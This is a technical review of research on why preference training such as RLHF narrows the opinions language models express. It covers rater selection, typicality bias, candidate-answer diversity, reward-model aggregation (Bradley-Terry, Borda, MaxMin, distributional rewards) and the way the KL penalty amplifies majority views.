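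The researchers ranked the models by how well their behavior fitted 75 principles drawn up by a separate, representative US panel. The model trained on the 145-person panel came first under all six ranking methods, and the weighted version beat the unweighted pool. The panel supplied far less data than the pool, so the quantity of data cannot explain its advantage. But the raters' judgments may not fully explain it either, because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. Replacing the raters therefore also replaced the questions and answers in the training data.

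Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, avoided this problem by drawing every rater's material from one set of prompts and answers about gender. Their 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany rated the answers for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They repeated this with seven models.

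Training on liberals' ratings improved emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than training on conservatives' ratings did, and training on white raters' ratings improved it by 4.7 points more than training on Black raters' did. Women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.4 points more than men's. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same kind of answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants had. This may partly explain the differences, because their ratings called for less change in the model.

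Raters within the same group often disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the results ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Even a developer who hired only conservatives would get many conflicting ratings. How the researchers handled that disagreement mattered more than the raters' gender, politics or ethnicity. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority verdict.

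Both experiments show that changing the raters can change a model's behavior under the same training method, but neither shows whether more varied raters lead to more varied answers. Sana and colleagues scored models on how well they followed a single set of principles, and Ali and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0, at which a model gives the same answer every time. Testing for narrowing would require training one model on ratings from a varied panel and another on ratings from a uniform panel, with identical prompts and answers, and then comparing the spread of many samples from each model.

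### Instructions that make raters agree

A demographically varied pool of raters can still judge alike, because developers select and train raters for agreement. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors partly on how often they agreed with its own researchers when ranking answers and flagging sensitive content. It also gave them guidelines, which it revised during the project. Contractors for *WebGPT* received a video and a detailed instruction document, then completed a paid trial while researchers checked their judgments. The researchers also monitored agreement throughout.

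This procedure makes sense when an answer can be right or wrong, since a rater who can't recognize an error adds only noise. On a question of values, it removes people for holding a minority view or teaches them to set that view aside. Raters still don't become unanimous. WebGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If they had split in the same proportions on every comparison, 73% agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16.

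PRISM offers a partial contrast, because Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines about what makes a good answer. Participants gave lower scores to replies containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and lower scores still to outright refusals. Yet Santurkar and colleagues point out that developers encourage their models to avoid taking sides on contentious subjects. If people without guidelines score such replies lower, a tuned model's habit of giving them probably comes more from developers' instructions and example answers than from raters' tastes. The evidence is limited, since the wording and format features that Kirk and colleagues examined explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

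If a guideline tells every rater to prefer the neutral answer, the data will favor neutrality whatever the raters believe. Instructions could therefore narrow the range of opinions, whereas rater demographics mostly affect which way opinions shift. Measuring the size of this effect would require the same people to judge the same answers with and without the guidelines, because descriptions of the procedures are not enough to estimate it.

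### A taste for familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a cause that would remain even if developers recruited a perfectly varied panel and gave it no instructions. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. If raters of every political persuasion share this tendency, their choices will favor conventional answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues call it typicality bias and describe it with the equation

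r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r is the reward that the raters' choices imply for answer y to prompt x, and r_true is how well the answer serves its purpose. The base model's probability for the answer, π_ref(y|x), is a proxy for familiarity, because a base model gives high probability to text that resembles what people usually write. The weight α is how strong the bias is, and ε(x) is noise that affects all answers to a prompt equally.

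*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more familiar answer had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation above average in relative familiarity was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation below. A second estimate, from 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, was lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

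The bias is well supported, but its interpretation is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and clear prose is often more predictable. Some of α may therefore reflect good writing that raters were right to reward.

Training against such a reward would narrow a model. In the idealized case where RLHF reaches its exact optimum, the tuned model's probabilities are

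π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ matters. A power above 1 acts like a lower sampling temperature and favors the most probable answer. Typicality bias acts as a tiebreaker, and ties should be common on questions with no single right answer.

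How much narrowing this predicts depends on the length of the answers. The equation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, so for an answer of n tokens the estimate must be divided by n. Suppose four equally good answers, each with a single wording, have base probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the leading answer rises to about 87% if the answers are one token long, 48% if they are ten tokens long, and only 41% if they are 100 tokens long. The measured bias could therefore be strong for very short answers and weak for paragraphs, unless the KL penalty is much smaller.

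This bias toward familiar wording may not carry over to opinions. "The city should close its center to cars" and "The city should not close its center to cars" differ by one word, and a base model may find them almost equally predictable. The bias would then barely lower the rating of an unpopular opinion written in ordinary prose, though it would do more to one that needs unfamiliar terms or an unusual line of argument. HelpSteer doesn't settle whether the bias affects opinions, because the researchers matched its answers on correctness and not on the positions they took.

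Typicality bias has one advantage over rater demographics as an explanation, because it predicts both the narrowing and which answers will gain probability, namely those the base model already favored. But sharpening keeps equally good answers in the same order of probability, so it can't explain a change in which one is most likely. Something else must have moved OpenAI's models from resembling poorer Americans to resembling richer ones.

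### Views that no rater could choose

Raters can only choose between the answers they see, and models usually write those answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, a religious user has to pick one of them, and the dataset records a preference for secular comfort.

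To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They used 60 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing. For each request, a participant chose among four replies: an ordinary one from Llama 3.3 70B and three the researchers had prepared, one balanced and two expressing opposite values. The main analysis used two contrasts that political scientists have found to account for much of the variation in values between societies: traditional and religious values versus secular and rational ones, and economic and physical security ("survival") versus individual autonomy ("self-expression").

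In every country, people's preferences centered on the balanced replies but spread widely in all directions. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to place each answer on the same scales. In English, nearly every model's answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people had preferences within the region covered by the models' answers.

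The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. People chose from replies written to express contrasting values, while the models gave their default replies. The main analysis also excluded every case in which a participant preferred the ordinary Llama reply, which removes some of the choices most favorable to the models' usual style. These objections don't affect a simpler count of how often each value appeared in four independent replies to the same request. On average, at least one reply expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Raising the temperature didn't reliably increase the range of values, since it varies the wording but not necessarily the values expressed.

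Zhang, Milli and colleagues next asked a model to write all four replies together and make them "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply rose from 30% to 53%. The model could evidently write such replies, but it seldom did by default.

#### The same judge with different answers

The researchers' training experiment reverses the design of Sana and colleagues by keeping the judge fixed and changing the answers. All versions used PRISM's prompts. One used independent samples from a single Llama model as the candidate answers, another used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and a third used answers that one model had written together to be diverse. GPT-4o always picked the answer closer to a chosen value, such as tradition. The researchers then trained Llama models on these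 choices with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning, and measured how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

The trained models won about half the time with independently sampled answers, no better than chance, and roughly 70 to 90% of the time with deliberately diverse ones. Using 21 models instead of one had made little difference, which suggests that developers cannot solve the problem just by collecting answers from more assistants. The judge, GPT-4o, makes mistakes (it agreed with human labels on 78 to 86% of test comparisons), but it was used throughout, so its errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

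This is the clearest evidence that what raters can teach a model is limited by the answers they are given to judge. It also casts doubt on how much Sana and colleagues could have achieved by changing the panel, since their raters had judged PRISM's original answers. Those answers become even more alike later in a conversation. Four models respond to a participant's first message, but from the second message onward both candidates come from the model the participant rated highest. Kirk and colleagues found that these pairs were closer in style and content, and that participants gave them closer ratings.

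The results of Bhatia and colleagues suggest that a model learns little about stance from a comparison between two answers with the same stance. Similar candidates therefore explain why preference training fails to bring back views that a model has stopped expressing, but they don't by themselves explain why it stopped. If supervised fine-tuning has already narrowed the model that generates the candidates, the preference data preserve that narrowness.

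Diverse candidate answers allow training to respond to different preferences, but the model's final range of opinions depends on how training uses them. In the training experiment, success meant moving the model toward one value, and a model that always gives traditional advice is no more varied than one that always gives secular advice.

Data that contain a population's actual spread of answers can restore variety, at least with supervised fine-tuning. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, in three of the four models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. Collecting more preference comparisons can't be expected to do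 the same because, as Skobelev and colleagues note, raters' shared taste for typical answers persists however many judgments developers gather.

To provide better comparisons, Zhang, Milli and colleagues released Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The first set of replies in each conversation includes three answers that a model wrote together so that they would differ in values. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas only one person judged each prompt in PRISM and in HH, an older Anthropic dataset with 115 raters. With one judgment per prompt, a developer can't tell whether a rater's view is unusual or shared by nearly everyone.

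### AI judges in place of people

Many developers now have a language model compare the answers because it is cheaper than paying people, but this doesn't remove the preference for familiar wording. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports how often five base models gave the higher probability to the answer that won a comparison, using 2,500 pairs from each of several datasets. Across the base models, the figure ranged from 57.5 to 60.2% for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had made the judgments. It ranged from 56.2 to 60.8% for a newer version of HelpSteer and from 51.6 to 56.4% for a set of summaries, both of which people had judged. These results give no reason to think GPT-4 is less biased than people, but they don't show that it is more biased either, because the datasets contain different tasks and answers and the test did not hold correctness constant.

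Using an AI judge doesn't widen the range of answers being compared either. In an experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, GPT-4o judged every comparison by the chosen value, but the trained models still learned almost nothing when the candidate answers were similar.

Replacing many human raters with a single AI judge can reduce the amount of disagreement in the data. Suppose people divide 60 to 40 over two answers about immigration. If many of them judge the pair, the data will show that division, and even a pool made up entirely of liberals would probably leave some trace of it. An AI judge with fixed instructions may choose the same answer every time, so the minority view is missing before anyone fits a reward model. Uniformity among raters is therefore a plausible explanation for narrowing when the judge is an AI, though it is a weak one when the raters are human. Murthy and colleagues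 found a modest loss of variety after tuning on AI preferences, which is compatible with this explanation, but they had no matching models trained on human judgments for comparison.

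## Reward models: one score for people who disagree

Even if a developer finds raters who disagree, shows them answers that take different positions, and keeps every vote, the reward model reduces those votes to a single score for each answer. The scores can preserve the size of a majority, but not who was in the minority or how much the question mattered to them, so an answer that serves people badly can get the top score. A top score alone doesn't make a model give that answer every time, and some proposed fixes would leave a model just as narrow.

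### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater perceives the worth of each answer as its score r plus a random error, and picks whichever answer seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution. The probability that the rater prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

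Now suppose that a share p of raters prefers A. Writing d for the gap r_A − r_B, the average loss on this pair is

L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. At that point, d = ln(p / (1 − p)). If 60% prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 90% prefer A, it is about 2.20.

Very different groups of people can produce the same score gap of 0.41. Six people in ten may always choose A while the other four always choose B. Everyone may be nearly indifferent and choose A 60% of the time. Or a fifth may always choose A while the rest choose each answer half the time. The optimization that follows determines how often a model trained on this score gives answer A, and it receives the same gap in all three cases.

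Many developers discard even the size of the majority. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that preference datasets typically reduce several raters' votes to one majority label. The reward model is then fitted to p = 1 for a 60/40 pair, just as it is for a unanimous one, and no finite gap between the two responses' scores is large enough to match that target. The gap keeps growing until other training data limits it or training ends.

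Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Diverging Preferences* by recovering the individual ratings behind two public datasets. Among pairs where at least one rater had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of those in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, which run from 1 to 5, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart where raters agreed and 0.86 apart where most saw a tie. Where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, much closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties. Training on every individual rating didn't fix this. However, most of the disagreements had little to do with opinions. Length played a part in about 40% of the disputed pairs the researchers examined, and format in 20 to 32%.

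### Two groups and three answers

In the earlier question of whether a city should close its center to cars, one answer argues for closing it (A), one for keeping it open (B), and one for closing it only at weekends (C). A majority of 60% ranks them A, C, B, and a minority of 40% ranks them B, C, A. A therefore beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and C beats B by the same margin.

One set of scores cannot reproduce all three results. If A is 0.41 above C, and C is 0.41 above B, then A must be 0.81 above B, which implies a 69% majority for A over B instead of the actual 60%. When raters compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. A comes first however strongly the two groups feel about the alternatives. The table gives three examples of how much each group might value them, on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (ideal).

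| Situation | Majority's value for A / B / C | Minority's value for A / B / C | Average for A / B / C | Best on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C nearly satisfies everyone | 1 / 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 1 / 0.9 | 0.60 / 0.40 / 0.90 | C |
| C satisfies hardly anyone | 1 / 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 1 / 0.1 | 0.60 / 0.40 / 0.10 | A |
| The majority hardly cares | 0.2 / 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 1 / 0.5 | 0.12 / 0.40 / 0.26 | B |

The votes are identical in all three rows. In the first row, a compromise that nearly everyone would welcome loses, and in the third, the minority's favorite loses although the minority has far more at stake. Collecting more votes of the same kind would not distinguish these cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that populations with fundamentally different welfare preferences can produce identical comparisons.

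### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgment but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the rater's identity. One example in the paper is a college advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of those users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students miss information they may need to afford college.

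Their main theorem shows that scores fitted to pooled preference data rank answers by Borda count, a long-studied voting rule that uses each answer's average share of the vote against its rivals. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins, summed over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by average vote share. In the city example, the Borda counts are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B.

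Borda does not always favor the majority's first choice. Suppose the developer adds a fourth answer, closing the center on Sunday mornings only, which both groups rank just below C. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but C wins all of its comparisons with the new answer, so its average win rate rises to 67%. C takes first place even though nobody's opinion of A or C has changed. The ranking therefore depends on which other answers the raters see, as well as on their opinions.

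Pooling is harmless when disagreement acts like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores then rank answers by average utility. But *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined datasets with repeated ratings and found that judgments often fall into clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering a little around an average. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, in general, no deterministic procedure can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda count tends to give extreme likes and dislikes too little weight, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of a fanatical minority.

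### A reward for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward cannot represent diverse groups. When a reward model is fitted to pooled data, its predictions approach the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data. If one group supplies 80% of the votes and prefers A 90% of the time, and the other group prefers A 10% of the time, the pooled figure is 74%, which describes neither group. The paper derives a minimum for the mismatch between the pooled reward and a group's own, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

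To test this, they had GPT-4 play users from two groups with different tastes and trained one reward model on all the choices. With equal numbers of users, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group had ten times as many users as the second, the figures were 72% and 42%. The 42% is worse than a coin toss because a score that follows the majority is systematically wrong about people who want the opposite.

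Their remedy first sorts users into groups without using group labels. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best fits that user's choices, refits each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats. With two groups, this placed every user correctly after four rounds. Each update to the language model then raises the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

For one pair of groups, GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers with those of the starting model, Tulu 2 7B. It preferred the resulting model's answers in 57.5% of comparisons when judging for the first group and 60.0% when judging for the second. With a single reward trained on the 10:1 data, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. With a single reward trained on balanced data, they were 56.0% and 52.0%, so correcting the group sizes would have recovered part of the minority's loss without changing the method.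 The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

Treating minorities better does not always make answers more varied. In the first row of the table, always answering C gives both groups 0.9, and no mixture of answers gives the worse-off group more, so maximizing the minimum would produce a single answer. In the second row, alternating evenly between A and B gives each group 0.5, so the same rule would produce an even split. The method also needs to know which choices came from the same user. The tests in *MaxMin-RLHF* used simulated tastes such as brevity and cheerfulness, which one review can satisfy together, unlike opposing views on whether to close the center.

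### Scores with a spread

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. The probability that A beats B is then the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's:

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of score values, which allows more than one peak. Training maximizes the probability of the raters' choices, as before.

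The researchers tested both versions of the reward model on Anthropic's HH dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They hid this difference from the models and measured the share of variation in scores that the answers accounted for. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower share on the combined data showed that the method could detect the conflict between the two criteria without labels.

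They then used the spread to avoid risky answers, ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of cases, compared with 13.4% for the cautious version with fixed score values. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

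This use of disagreement is sensible for jailbreaks, but the same caution could narrow a model further if applied to opinions. The city's A and B each have a large group that finds them worthless, so a ranking by worst reactions puts C first, even in the table's second row, where C satisfies hardly anyone.

Developers can still use distributional scores to find where people disagree. In tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, these scores were better than ordinary ones at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread itself is harder to interpret. A 60/40 vote on a single pair fits both a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 and a difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying every mean and every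 standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted votes unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale. To set it, they also ask whether an individual answer passes a low standard and whether it passes a high one. In their experiments, other reward models or AI judges answered these questions, which may introduce views that the original raters didn't hold.

### Several rewards in the raters' proportions

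Halpern and colleagues come closest to a remedy for narrowing itself. They replace the single reward with a small set of rewards, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the rewards that rank the first answer higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the city example, a reward with weight 0.6 that ranks the answers A, C, B and a reward with weight 0.4 that ranks them B, C, A would together be perfectly calibrated. A developer could tune a separate model to each reward and pick one at random for each request, with probability equal to its reward's weight. Users would then receive A 60% of the time and B 40%. The developer could also show both models' answers together or let users choose.

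The method doesn't require rater identities. It fits one reward model to the vote shares, then repeatedly fits another to the remaining error and adjusts the weights. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but the number needed to reach a given average squared error grows only in proportion to one over that error.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, three with human judgments and one with scores from other models. On held-out prompts, two to four rewards achieved a lower error than any single reward that always sides with the majority, and the gains leveled off at about six. However, a reward that only picks a winner has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a pair where people split 60/40, while a Bradley–Terry reward gap of 0.41 corresponds to a probability of about 60% and has almost no error.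 The experiment therefore shows that a few rankings represent a divided public better than one ranking does, but not that they predict vote shares better than one graded score. The researchers compared the rewards' rankings of sampled answers and found them distinct, but they didn't tune a language model to each reward.

A set of rewards can match every pairwise vote and still lose a view. The city's three 60/40 results would also occur if 20% of the public ranked the answers A, C, B, 40% ranked them A, B, C, and 40% ranked them C, B, A. Rewards with those rankings and weights would be perfectly calibrated, but none would rank B first, so the tuned models would give A 60% of the time, C 40%, and B never. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise votes are not enough to determine how many people put each answer first, and that finding out would require rankings or choices from larger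 sets.

### How much average welfare is lost

These remedies are based on the assumption that pooling people into one reward does serious damage. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how serious that damage can be. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and let the user choose A over B with probability σ(s(u_A − u_B)), where s is how sharply choices respond to utility. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the tuned model delivers. A distortion of 1 means that the model achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that it may deliver only half of that.

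Some loss is unavoidable, because votes understate strong feelings. With s = 5, a utility difference of 0.1 leads a user to choose the better answer 62% of the time, and a difference of 1 leads to 99%. The stakes are ten times as high, but the lead over an even split is only about four times as large. If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

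which is about 2.5 for s = 5. Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF that trains a model to hold its own in head-to-head votes against every other permitted model, achieves this bound. Without a limit on how far the model may move from the reference model, RLHF's worst case lies between the bound and its square, about 6.4.

With such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in s. The proof uses three answers. Most people love answer c, find answer a slightly useful and have no use for answer b, which only a tiny minority loves. Raters compare answers a and b almost only with c, and both usually lose, but the minority's votes give b a slightly better record. The reference model almost never writes c, and the limit keeps the trained model from learning to. Training therefore moves the model to b, which has a higher score than a. This outcome hurts the majority, so a single reward does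 not always sacrifice minorities.

The example depends on raters mostly judging an answer that the model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference model itself. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show that the exponential loss is caused by this mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the model gives. They analyze RLHF with a cap on the scores. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to s times a measure of the mismatch, and without a mismatch RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. A summary published with the paper concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. A developer who collects votes on its own SFT model's answers should have little mismatch, but one who reuses a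 public dataset of other models' answers may have more.

This is a good defense of RLHF as a way to serve the average user, but it doesn't answer the objection that RLHF narrows the range of opinions. The average utility of a mixture of answers is the weighted average of their separate utilities, so no mixture can beat the best single answer. In the table's first row, always answering C yields 0.90. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40%, in proportion to the public's first choices, yields only 0.52, less than the 0.60 from always answering A. The model with the highest average utility therefore always gives the same answer to a question, unless a KL penalty keeps it close to the model it started from or several answers tie for first place. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) explicitly defines the ideal reward for a diverse population as a single function, the average of all users' utilities.

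Nash learning has the same problem. In the city example, A beats both rivals, so without a limit on how far training could move it, the model would always answer A. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) also points out that Nash learning's welfare guarantee covers only the population as a whole, and a subgroup may do much worse. The paper considers models that adapt their answers to a user's settings or saved history. If each group in the city received its favorite answer, average utility in the first row would rise to 1. The model's answers would then vary across the public, but each person would still see only one view.

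### Opinions the raters did not supply

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on raters' votes, and the original model's leanings can survive that training and affect the scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

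Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, the models built on Llama consistently ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. The base models showed the same difference before any tuning.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The difference between the Llama and Gemma models shrank early in training, but with 77,000 preference pairs it leveled off without closing. About 100,000 preference pairs seemed necessary to overcome most of it, and even that many didn't close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on the other two. These results show a shift in values that the raters didn't choose, but they don't show a narrower range of opinions.

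In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score every option of survey questions, converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with people's opinions. On questions from PRISM, similarity to the participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match, so the choice of reward model matters a good deal. On OpinionQA, the groups that each model matched best were largely the same, and included Southerners, people with less formal education and those earning under $30,000. Scores that differ little between options could explain part of this, since lower-income Americans' answers are spread more evenly across the options than those of richer Americans. Telling a reward model to judge as a member of a particular group hardly changed its match with that group.

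The leanings a reward model inherits should matter most where the votes are least informative, as when both answers in a pair take the same stance. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs in common datasets are like this, so on contested questions much of the score may come from the underlying language model. Christian and colleagues tested single words, not policy positions, so nobody has yet measured how large that share is.

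## Optimization: how a small majority becomes near-certainty

When 60% of raters prefer one answer to another, a well-fitted reward model scores the two answers 0.41 apart, which still reflects a divided public. RLHF can then train a model to give the majority's answer 98% of the time, even if every step of the training works as intended. This percentage depends mostly on the weight of the KL penalty and on which answer the model favored beforehand.

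### The model that maximizes the objective

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty, which holds the model π close to the reference model π_ref. Without the penalty, the best strategy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time. Xiao and colleagues point out that a 51/49 vote would then be enough to remove the minority's answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) adds that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

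The penalty prevents this extreme, and the optimum then has an exact formula. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The terms in the inner square brackets don't sum to one. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

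π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. To find it, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescale the results to sum to one. For any two answers, Z cancels out:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] · exp( (r_A − r_B) / β )

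With a 60/40 vote, exp(r_A − r_B) is 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of A, the majority's answer, by 1.5^(1/β). The table shows A's share at the optimum for three reference models.

| KL weight β | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 30% | Reference gives A 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 49% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 76% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 96% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.9% | 97% |

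Only one cell matches the public's 60%, the one where β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

### Amplified gaps and inherited bias

The penalty gets weaker further down the table, which amplifies the majority. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the vote shares to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, the vote is 80/20 and β is 0.1. If the reference model favors neither answer, the minority's answer then appears about once in a million attempts.

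*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability. The proof is sound, but that probability can be so small that the answer is lost in practice, for example if it appears only once in a million attempts.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 may therefore be a stronger penalty in one project than in another. The table assumes that the reward model has learned the correct gap of 0.41. If it has overfitted the votes and exaggerates the gap, a larger β can compensate, a possibility that Xiao and colleagues discuss.

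Each row of the table shows the bias that a tuned model inherits from its reference model. If the reference model gives the majority's answer a 30% probability and β is 1, tuning raises that probability only to 39%, so the tuned model still favors the view that most raters rejected. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the β at which two answers become equally likely. In this example that value is 0.48, and the majority's answer leads only if β is lower.

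Both answers keep at least a 10% share only if β is above 0.13. No single β can balance the answers to every question. A β of 0.48 splits them evenly here, but it would leave the majority's answer at about 2% on a question where the reference model gave it 1%.

When two answers have equal scores, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If supervised fine-tuning has made a view rare, it stays rare when raters like it just as much as the alternative. To make it common again, raters would have to prefer it by enough to overcome the reference model's bias.

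The formula applies to complete answers, and a view's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it. Training therefore amplifies differences in style exponentially, as it does differences in substance. Suppose raters are evenly divided on the substance, but the reference model's answers for one side are clumsily written and score 0.3 lower. At a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds against that side by e³, or about 20. Length and format account for many disagreements between raters, so a view could disappear for reasons unrelated to its popularity.

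### Why better scores would not prevent it

Xiao and colleagues argue that narrowing would persist even with an "oracle" reward model that reproduced the raters' vote shares exactly. If so, it doesn't depend on the reward model flaws cited in many explanations. The table assumes an oracle model, and most of its entries are still far from 60%. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model practically ignores the minority.

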